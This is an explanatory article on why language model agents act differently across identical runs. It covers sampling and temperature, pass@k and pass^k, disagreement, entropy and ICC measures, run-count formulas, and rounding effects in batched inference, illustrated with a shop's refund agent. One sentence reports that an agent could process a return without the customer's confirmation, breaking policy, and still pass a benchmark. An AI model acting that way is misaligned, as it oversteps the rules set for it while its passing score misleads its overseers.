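# Run-to-run inconsistency in language model agents

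## What it means for an agent to act differently on the same input

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model writes an instruction, the program carries it out with a tool such as a database search or a payment system, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next instruction. Run-to-run inconsistency is the tendency of such an agent to act differently when given the same task twice with the same settings. A chatbot's answers usually differ mainly in wording from run to run, but an agent may pay a refund on one run and refuse it on the next, edit different files to fix the same bug, or place a medical order on some runs but not others.

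### From a token to a refund

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the mechanics with the example of a customer who writes to a shop to dispute a refund. The shop's agent has tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and passing the case to a human. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the instructions and the refund policy, lists the tools, returns their results to the model and ends the run. A run is one complete attempt at the task, and its trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results.

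The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which comes to six of them. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the choice strays from the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal work this through with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each of which names a whole action. (Real action names run over several tokens, but the argument is the same: once one token in the written action differs, the action can differ.)

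| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate to a human | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The program then draws a random number to pick the token. Given the same request at temperature 1, this toy agent looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and denies the request outright in about 2. Greedy decoding, the intended behaviour at temperature zero, skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token.

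Each token a model produces is added to the text it uses to generate the next one. Actions affect later steps in a similar way, because the scaffold carries out the action in the finished text and adds the result to the model's input. A run that starts by looking up the order will soon have the purchase date in its input, while one that starts with a clarifying question will have the customer's reply instead and base its later choices on that. This path dependence is why a small early difference between runs can become a large one.

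The natural description of an agent's behaviour on a fixed input is a probability distribution over actions. The probability of a particular trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of a final action is the sum over all the trajectories that lead to it. Suppose a customer makes a refund request that the shop should grant under its policy, and the agent pays the refund with probability 0.80, escalates with probability 0.15 and denies with probability 0.05. These three probabilities describe the agent's behaviour on that request, and each run is one draw from the distribution.

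A computer's random number generator is deterministic, so if someone fixes its starting point (the seed) along with the model, the text and the exact arithmetic, the "draw" comes out the same every time. Hydari and Iqbal's formal treatment describes the output as a sample from a distribution when the generator's state is not fixed, and as a plain function when it is. Treating several runs as separate draws also assumes that no run affects a later one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) meets this condition by using fresh seeds and tools that search a fixed collection of documents. The condition fails if runs share a database that earlier runs have modified, as when a refund agent writes notes into the customer's file.

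### What "the same input" has to hold fixed

The customer's message is a small part of the input. The model also receives the scaffold's instructions, descriptions of the tools, any documents retrieved by a search step, and the agent's memory of earlier conversations. The input also includes what the tools can read, such as the order database, the files, and the clock. If the order's status changes from "shipped" to "delivered" between two runs, a different decision on the second may be correct. The model version, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the step limit are also part of the input.

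Researchers usually get this control by building an artificial environment. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents ten simulated tools, such as contacts, calendar and email, that always return the same output for the same request. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, replayed tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read de-identified patient records and write medical orders. The benchmark never carries out the orders, so there is no state to reset between runs. The researchers confirmed this by checking the record server, which held no service requests even though the agents had written 189 across 1,000 runs.

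Differences caused by rewording the request are prompt sensitivity, not run-to-run inconsistency. If the customer writes "I want my money back" instead of "please refund me", the input has changed, even though its meaning hasn't.

Most people who use agents rent the model from a company and reach it over the internet, and they can't fix everything on the list. OpenAI offers a seed setting for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, with a fingerprint code that shows when the company has changed its own configuration. Microsoft, which documents the same two features, warns that responses can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Anthropic tells its customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. (The causes lie in the computing system, partly in how servers group different customers' requests together, and a later section takes them up.)

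Some of the controls are disappearing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that Mehta measured, for retirement from its own interface on November 30, 2026. After that date, nobody can repeat the measurement there.

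For a hosted model, "the same input" can only mean that everything the user can specify is the same. This condition is weaker than a controlled experiment would require, but it is the one the shop operates under. Variation from the provider's side reaches the shop's customers just as variation from the random draw does.

### Trajectory, action, verdict

Two runs can differ at three levels, and the levels come apart more often than one might expect.

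Two runs on the same input can differ in trajectory, action or verdict. The trajectory is the sequence of steps the agent takes, and it is the most sensitive of the three to differences between runs. For example, one run reads the refund policy and then looks up the order, while another looks up the order first, and both pay the refund. The action is what the agent does to the world, which here means paying the refund, denying it or escalating the request. The verdict is the pass or fail that a benchmark assigns. If a run passes only when the customer receives the refund, a run that denies the request and a run that escalates it both fail, so the verdict is the same even though the customer's experience differs.

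Bellibatlu and colleagues found this pattern when they ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. With one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the agent wrote an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the set of orders differed across the five runs. In 22 of them, the benchmark still returned the same verdict all five times. Almost all of those verdicts were failures, so the agent was usually failing in different ways that the score didn't distinguish. The study used small models that could run on a hospital's own hardware, and the researchers don't claim that the rates carry over to anything else. Whatever the rates, though, any grader that reduces behaviour to pass or fail can give the same verdict to different actions.

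Comparing actions requires deciding when two actions are the same, and that decision can change the results a lot. Two runs in the same study requested a referral with the same procedure code, but one labelled it "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and the other "Orthopedic surgery referral". A clinician would call that one order. Other runs sent orders to different addresses on the record server. That difference decides whether the patient gets the referral, because when the researchers sent one identical order to both addresses, the server created it at the first and rejected it at the second. A comparison of raw text counts both cases as disagreement, and a comparison of procedure codes counts neither. Telling the harmless difference from the serious one requires knowing how the receiving system behaves.

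### Repeating itself and being right

Return to the request that the policy says to grant, and imagine four agents that each handle it ten times.

| | Usually right | Usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same action every time | Pays in 10 runs of 10 | Denies in 10 runs of 10 |
| Action varies | Pays in 7, denies in 3 | Pays in 3, denies in 7 |

The agent at the top right is perfectly consistent. It might misread a 30-day refund window as 14 days on every run. Rerunning it would never expose the mistake because the answer would always be the same, so somebody has to check the answer against the policy.

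Real agents also make consistent mistakes. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and called a question consistent if the ten runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions. Depending on the model, 5.5 to 10 percent of the questions were consistent but had a wrong majority answer. Such questions made up 61 percent of the errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four, and 25 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. These shares are probably a little high, because among the hardest questions, about 30 percent of the consistent answers marked wrong were right answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Many of the repeated mistakes were still real, which suggests that as an agent becomes more consistent, repeated runs will fail to reveal a larger share of its remaining errors.

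Accuracy has the opposite blind spot. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe two agents that both succeed 60 percent of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has a 60 percent chance on every task. An average success rate can't distinguish them. The shop would much prefer the first, since it could find out which kinds of request the agent gets wrong and send those to a person. With the second there is no such list to make. (Measures such as pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed, do tell the two apart; the next section covers them.)

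### When the difference matters

Plenty of variation is harmless, and some of it is welcome. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming agent would be a poor one if it produced the same ideas every time. A coding agent that adds the same check to a login form on each run may start with the page the user sees or with the server behind it. Either order is fine, although the variation makes the change harder to audit. Wording nearly always varies. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks, and the final messages matched exactly less than 5 percent of the time, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order.

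Yagubyan goes further and calls differences in the arguments of a tool call (the search phrase, the date format) benign, because they did not predict failure, whereas differences in which tools the agent called did. That seems right for those tasks, where many of the differences were as small as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. But it looks unsafe as a general rule, since in medicine the argument may be the dose. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that queries a database for customers whose status is "active" on one run and "active or pending" on another. The agent uses the same tool both times but gets a different set of customers.

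Variation becomes hazardous when an action has consequences, is hard to undo, and isn't checked first. Removing any one of these conditions reduces the problem. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents with the same success rate, one of which occasionally misnames a folder while the other occasionally deletes documents permanently from a shared drive. They also compare agents with and without human review. An inconsistent coding assistant is merely annoying when a programmer reviews each suggestion, and they credit this review for the wide adoption of such assistants despite their imperfect reliability. A customer-service agent that works unattended has no such review, so its output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful with review but unacceptable without it.

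The shop's refund agent is mostly in the second setting, and a test before launch would do little to reveal it. Deterministic software that handles a case correctly once will handle the identical case correctly again. But the agent that denies a valid refund 5 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of passing any single test. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent.

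Inconsistency also raises a question of fairness, which an average conceals. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. If its true approval rate is 60 percent, two customers with the same case have a 48 percent chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of receiving different answers. The airline could face legal liability as well as angry customers.

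If 1,000 customers a day bring the shop's agent the same valid request, and each run independently has a 5 percent chance of denying it, the expected number of wrongful denials is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), roughly 7, so nearly every day has between 36 and 64 wrongful denials. The chance of a day with none is about 5 in 10²³.

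An agent that always did the same thing would get either none of these cases wrong or all 1,000. Getting all 1,000 wrong would be far worse for one day, but a thousand identical complaints would probably get the agent switched off by the afternoon. Fifty denials scattered among 950 correct decisions look like isolated mishaps. If an engineer reruns one of them, the agent will most likely decide it correctly. Ten reruns would reproduce the error at least once only 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and if none do, the engineer may well close the ticket.

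## How consistency is measured and how many runs it takes

An engineer who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing the refund agent's 5 percent error at least once has to run the request 59 times, since the chance of 59 correct runs in a row (0.95⁵⁹) is just under 5 percent. After ten correct runs out of ten, the true failure rate on that request could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent at the same level takes 299 successes in a row. Researchers more often run each task three, five or ten times, and they get useful results from so few runs by averaging over many tasks. How to interpret those results depends on which quantity they average.

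### Success at least once and success every time

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its runs are independent. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k

With k = 1, both equal p. A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. These formulas distinguish the two kinds of agent that Rabanser and colleagues described. At an overall success rate of 80 percent, the erratic agent has a 0.8 chance of solving each task, while the predictable agent always solves the same 80 percent of tasks.

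| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| Predictable agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Raising the predictable agent's average success rate to the fifth power would also give 0.33, hiding the difference between the two agents. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against this shortcut. They say each task's success rate must be raised to the fifth power before averaging across tasks.

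Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, which it suits because unit tests can pick out the one attempt that runs correctly. An agent handling a customer's refund request usually gets only one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs of this kind. It gave agents 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with a database, a written policy and a customer played by GPT-4. A run passed, whatever steps the agent took, if the database ended in the one correct state and the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed.

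With GPT-4o, the agent solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent. If every task had had the same 61 percent chance of success, pass^8 would have been 2 percent (0.61⁸), so the agent must have been nearly reliable on many of the tasks and much worse on others. The figure also includes some prompt sensitivity, since the simulated customer worded things differently from run to run. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still pass.

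### Estimating from a record of runs

Nobody knows p. What researchers have for each task is a record of m runs with c successes, and Yao and colleagues estimate the two probabilities from it like this:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. The pass^k formula gives the share of all groups of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, that is 56 groups out of 252, or 0.22.

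Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.33. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates on average, because a lucky record raises the result by more than an equally unlucky record lowers it.

When k is close to m, however, the unbiased formula's estimate for a single task is close to useless. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs, computes a pass^8 of 2.2 percent, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. The arithmetic is right, since only 1 of the 45 possible groups of eight runs avoids both failures, but if the agent's true success rate is 0.8, the chance is 17 percent. Ten runs of such an agent give an estimate of 1 if all ten succeed, 0.20 if nine do, 0.02 if eight do, and 0 otherwise. Over many repetitions these estimates average out to the correct 0.17, while the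 simple power would average 0.29. Because each estimate can be so far from 0.17, the formula is informative only when averaged over a large set of tasks.

Both formulas also need m to be a count of independent runs, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows what goes wrong when m is the number of unit tests instead. In its example, two invented coding agents each submit one solution that passes 40 percent of its tests (4 of 10 and 2 of 5). Using the test counts gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the first agent and 1.000 for the second, even though each ran only once.

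### What pass@k and pass^k reveal together

When k equals the number of recorded runs, pass^k is the share of tasks the agent solved every time, and pass@k is the share it solved at least once. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78 percent and a pass^10 of about 36 percent for an agent that operates a desktop computer. So the agent solved about 36 percent of the tasks in every run, about 42 percent in only some runs, and about 22 percent in none.

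The pair of measures can also show what kind of improvement a change has brought. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on five sets of business tasks. Single-run success rose in all five, most of all in banking support, from 48 to 62 percent. Pass@20 hardly moved, while the estimates of pass^k went up. The training had mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do. (Even in banking support, 28 of the 104 tasks had a lower success rate afterwards, though some of those drops will be noise.)

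Pass^k by itself is a poor measure of inconsistency, because a low score can reflect consistent failure. An agent that denies every valid refund has a pass^5 of 0, and one that grants them one time in five scores almost the same. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *SEATauBench* by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. The ratio is the probability that, given a randomly chosen successful run, two further runs of the same task would also succeed. On customer-service tasks fully translated into five Asian languages, Qwen3-235B was the least likely of the three models tested to solve a task but had the highest ratio, 0.63, so it was fairly dependable on the few tasks it could do. The ratio still ignores how the agent behaves on the tasks it fails.

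The choice between reporting pass@k and pass^k depends on whether someone will be there to retry when a run fails. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, reports pass^5 from five runs per task and omits pass@k, on the grounds that its intended users won't keep retrying until something works.

### Comparing actions

All the measures so far are based on the verdict, and different actions can lead to the same verdict. To find out whether the agent does the same thing each time, researchers have to compare the actions.

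Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of runs of the same task that differ in the action. If the agent takes action a with probability q_a, its expected value is

D = 1 − Σ q_a²

The refund agent that pays with probability 0.80, escalates with 0.15 and denies with 0.05 has D = 1 − (0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.335, so two customers with the same case have about a one in three chance of being treated differently.

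A simpler statistic is the share of tasks on which the runs differed at least once. It has a serious flaw, which is that it grows with the number of runs while the agent stays the same. For an agent that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the chance that k runs are not all alike is 1 − 0.8^k − 0.2^k:

| Runs per task | Differed at least once | Expected pairwise disagreement |
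|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.32 |

This agent would look almost twice as inconsistent in a study with ten runs as in a study with three. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that an agent's medical orders differed in all 43 tasks over five runs. That figure also depends on the number of runs, so it isn't directly comparable with a three-run result.

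The number of distinct action sequences, which Mehta counted over ten runs, also tends to rise with more runs. Mehta's agreement score, the share of runs that give the most common answer, tends to fall. An agent that is equally likely to give either of two answers scores 0.75 on average over three runs and 0.62 over ten, although the true share is 0.5.

Entropy is another way to summarize the spread of actions:

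H = −Σ q_a log₂ q_a

Entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and 0.88 bits for the refund agent. The maximum for three actions is 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. Entropy gives more weight to rare actions than pairwise disagreement does. The 5 percent denial accounts for a quarter of the refund agent's entropy but only a seventh of its disagreement. That may be an advantage when the rare action is the harmful one, provided there are enough runs to catch it. Five runs have a 77 percent chance of containing no denial.

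An entropy score also depends on which actions are counted together. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) pools the types of action an agent takes within one or more runs. An agent that always looks up the order, reads the policy, pays the refund and writes a note would score 2 bits, even though every run is the same. The score measures how varied the actions are, and measuring inconsistency requires comparing runs at the same point in the task. According to the paper, low entropy can be a sign of rigidity and high entropy a sign of useful exploration.

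### Comparing whole sequences

For runs of several steps, Yagubyan measured agreement on tools and on arguments separately. The tool measure counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. The argument measure compares the two runs at each step and divides the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both. Agreement averaged 0.87 on tools and 0.69 on arguments across all models and tasks.

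Two runs of the refund agent each call the payment tool with an order number, an amount and a note. If only the wording of the note differs, the runs share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. They also score 0.5 if only the amount differs, although the customer then receives a different sum of money.

Matching steps by number can also make similar runs look inconsistent. Suppose one run looks up the order, pays a refund and writes a note, while another reads the policy first and then does the same three things. Their agreement on tools is 0.75. But matching by step number pairs calls to different tools, which Yagubyan's method scores as zero, so their agreement on arguments is 0 even though both runs paid the same refund.

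*GraphACM* (2026) avoids the alignment problem by comparing only actions that different runs took from the same state. Tool names and arguments must match exactly, so a harmless change such as "Alice" to "alice" would still count as disagreement. A state that only one run reached scores zero because there is nothing to compare. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses four separate distances, based on how often each type of action occurs, how many edits turn one sequence into the other, which pairs of consecutive actions the sequences share, and whether their first actions match. Frequency alone would treat "pay, then check the policy" and "check the policy, then pay" as identical.

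All of these measures would give a perfect score to the agent that denies every valid refund in the same way.

### Intraclass correlation

Some benchmarks produce an amount instead of a pass or fail. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, had agents run a simulated export shop with $80,000 of starting capital and scored each run by the shop's final net worth. They ran 15 models ten times each in the same simulated market. The 150 scores varied partly because some models are better at business than others, and partly because the same model did better on some runs. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the models:

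ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance of the models' true averages and σ_w² is the variance among reruns of one model. Near 1, one run per model is enough to rank them. Near 0, a single run says almost nothing about which model is better.

In the raw scores, 64.8 percent of the variation lay between models and 35.2 percent within them. The ICC for a single run is a little lower than the first figure, 0.626, because even ten-run averages contain some luck, and the formula for σ_b² subtracts it. Averaging k runs divides the rerun variance by k, which gives

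ICC_k = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

or 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten. Pan and colleagues also split each model's ten runs into random halves, 50,000 times over. The two halves agreed on the top three models in 98.7 percent of the splits.

An ICC depends heavily on which models are compared. These 15 had averages ranging from $20,856 to $188,488, so it was easy to tell the best from the worst. Applying the same formula to the published averages and standard deviations of only the top three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5) gives an ICC of zero, because their averages are no further apart than reruns of a single model could easily produce. These three do seem to be the leading group, but their order is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but lost money in one of its ten runs, a risk the average hides. The other two never lost money. All 150 runs used one simulated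 market, so they can't show whether the ranking would hold in another.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to one agent at a time, with tasks in place of models, so σ_b² is the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task. The predictable agent, which always solves the same 80 percent of tasks, has an ICC of 1, and the erratic one has an ICC of 0. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6 percent correctly, with an ICC of 0.30. GPT-5 answered 44.2 percent correctly, with an ICC of 0.63.

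Each question was run 64 times. With two runs per question, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.43, and it fell steadily as more runs were added. Averages from a few runs differ by chance, and the estimate counts those chance differences as real differences between questions.

Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that ICC can be low either because the agent is erratic or because the tasks are about equally hard for it. A refund agent that is right 95 percent of the time on every request has an ICC of 0, while one that is right half the time on half the requests, and never on the others, has an ICC of 0.33.

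This complicates one of their own results. On FRAMES, a set of questions that draw on several documents, GPT-5 with search was more accurate than GPT-4o with search (77 against 64 percent) but had a much lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74), which they interpreted as a loss of stability. The rerun variance implied by their figures rose from about 0.06 to 0.09, but the variance between questions also halved, which alone would have lowered the ICC to about 0.58. This supports their recommendation to publish the rerun variance next to the ICC.

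### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents attempt every task in a benchmark n times. Each run through the tasks gives a score, and σ is the standard deviation of that score across runs. The difference between the two agents' average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

At the usual 5 percent significance level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a true difference Δ to clear that bar 80 percent of the time (this is the test's power), Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all:

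Δ ≥ 2.80 × σ√(2/n)

n ≥ 2 × 2.80² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, derived this formula for their 60,000-run coding study, where the median σ was 1.5 percentage points. With that σ, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 sweeps per agent (15.7 × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8, rounded up). A 1-point gain takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of sweeps needed, and a 5-point gain takes only 2. On their 500-task benchmark, comparing two agents therefore takes 9,000 runs in total to detect a 2-point gain and 36,000 to detect a 1-point gain.

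With one sweep per agent, two copies of the same agent would differ in score by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A single-sweep improvement of that size is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

The formula treats σ as known and the scores as normally distributed. Estimating σ from the same runs adds roughly one sweep per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 configurations for normality and 11 passed, although they acknowledge that the test is weak with only ten scores per configuration. Other papers have adopted the method. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), for example, ran each of its pairings 52 times on a single coding task.

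Comparing models takes many more runs when results vary more from run to run. In Business Arena, the average results of the top two models differ by $19,621. If that gap is real, confirming it would take about 136 runs of each model.

A difference in averages doesn't show which tasks changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues add McNemar's paired test, which counts the tasks that became consistently solved (b) and those that stopped being consistently solved (c), and computes (b − c)² / (b + c). With 30 gains and 10 losses the result is 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance, and the separate counts still show the 10 losses. Whether a task counts as consistently solved depends on the number of runs. A task with a 90 percent success rate has a 73 percent chance of passing all of three runs and a 35 percent chance of passing all of ten. For smaller changes, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues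 use Wilcoxon's test to compare the number of successes on each task.

### More runs or more tasks

The sample-size formula answers a question about one fixed set of tasks. A shop usually wants to know how an agent will handle requests that weren't in the test, and for that the tasks themselves are a sample. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

τ²/M + w/(N × M)

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and w is the average rerun variance within a task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

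For a fixed total number of runs, testing more tasks with fewer runs each gives a more precise estimate of average success. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each, when the variance between tasks is five times the rerun variance. Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, with at least two per task for pairwise disagreement and at least k for pass^k.

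*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 chains of successive scaffold (or "harness") versions and measured how much the score changed from the start of each chain to the end. The changes had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, so the smallest average gain the study could reliably detect was about 6.4 points. Rerunning every version without limit might lower that only to 5.9, because most of the variation was probably between chains. Adding chains would lower it further, but at $671 each, a study with 126 chains would cost about $85,000.

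## Tests of the computing system: why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

The formulas for sample size use an estimate of rerun variance, whatever its cause. When an agent's tools, files and instructions stay the same between runs, the variance has two sources, the random draw that picks each token and rounding in the arithmetic that computes the token scores. Rounding remains a source when the temperature is zero.

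### From scores to a token

In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the model gives "look up the order" a score of 2.5. To compute this score, the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight that belongs to the token, and adds the products: 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. A real model adds thousands of products for each token, and the layers that produce the list also compute long sums.

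Dividing the softmax formula for one token by the formula for another leaves a simple ratio between their probabilities:

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

"Escalate to a human" scores 1.35, which is 1.15 lower than looking up the order. At temperature 1, the agent is about 3 times as likely to look up the order as to escalate, and at temperature 0.1 it is about 99,000 times as likely. If the gap were only 0.001, the odds would be 1.001 to 1 at temperature 1 and 1.01 to 1 at temperature 0.1, so the two options would remain almost equally likely even at a low temperature. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so software switches to greedy decoding, which always picks the higher-scoring option, even when it leads by only 0.001.

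### What a seed fixes

At any temperature above zero, the program lays the options' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number, and picks the option whose range contains it. At temperature 1, "look up the order" covers 0 to 0.637, "escalate" covers 0.637 to 0.839, "ask a clarifying question" covers 0.839 to 0.981, and "deny" covers the rest, so a random number of 0.70 selects "escalate".

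Fixing the seed repeats the sequence of random numbers but leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the shop happens to choose a seed whose first number is 0.99, the agent will deny this request on every run, although the model gives denial a probability of only 0.019. Ten identical denials would be the same unlucky draw repeated ten times, even though they would look like a firm decision. Someone would have to try many seeds to discover that denial is rare.

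A fixed seed also doesn't guarantee that customers who word the same request differently will be treated the same. New wording changes the probabilities, and if the model writes one extra token early on, every later random number is used for a different choice.

On a shared server, a request's position among the other requests may change from run to run, and this can change the random numbers the request receives. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the state of the random number generator to each request, so that it receives the same numbers in any position.

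### Sums that depend on their order

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. A machine that keeps three significant digits can therefore get two different totals for 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 at every step and finishes with 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and rounds their sum, 1,008, to 1,010.

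*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result.

The order of addition changes because servers process many customers' requests together, in batches, to keep chips busy. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers. When the request is alone, the chip splits the work between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each processor takes whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would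 produce 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

The server produces exactly the same output when given exactly the same batch of requests, but a customer can't control which other requests are in the batch. Many accounts instead attribute the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the researcher Horace He, shows why that explanation is inadequate. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) gives exactly the same result each time, and finishing order doesn't normally affect sums in the kernels, the chip-level programs that run a language model.

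Servers also split long prompts into pieces and reuse stored results from earlier requests. Like changes in batch size, both can change how the additions are grouped, and therefore the output. This probably matters more for agents than for chatbots answering one question, because an agent sends the model a growing history at every step.

### How a near-tie flips

Horace He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

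At the first point where the runs diverged, two randomly chosen runs had less than a 2 percent chance of differing, and the difference was harmless because Queens is part of New York City. By the end of the answer, at least 92 percent of pairs differed somewhere, since no single version of the text appeared in more than 78 of the 1,000 runs.

Yuan and colleagues recorded the probabilities at one such fork. The model gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent in another. By the ratio formula, the two scores differed by ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and by almost nothing in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, which suggests that the two runs differed by a single rounding step in one score.

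At temperature 1, that step would have moved the probability of "know" by only about three percentage points. At temperature zero it replaces one token with another. For a small change δ in a token's score, the change in its probability is roughly

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × δ / T

At temperature 1, a rounding step of 0.125 in a logit changes a probability of 0.5 by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1 points. At lower temperatures, the same step causes a larger change in the probabilities of nearly tied tokens.

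Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these movements in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of chip. They batched each test question with 1 to 15 other questions and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step across 50 runs. For about 90 percent of those tokens, the probability moved by less than 0.01 percent. The large movements occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The underlying scores moved by similar amounts across the whole range, as the formula would predict. The pattern was much the same across models and chips.

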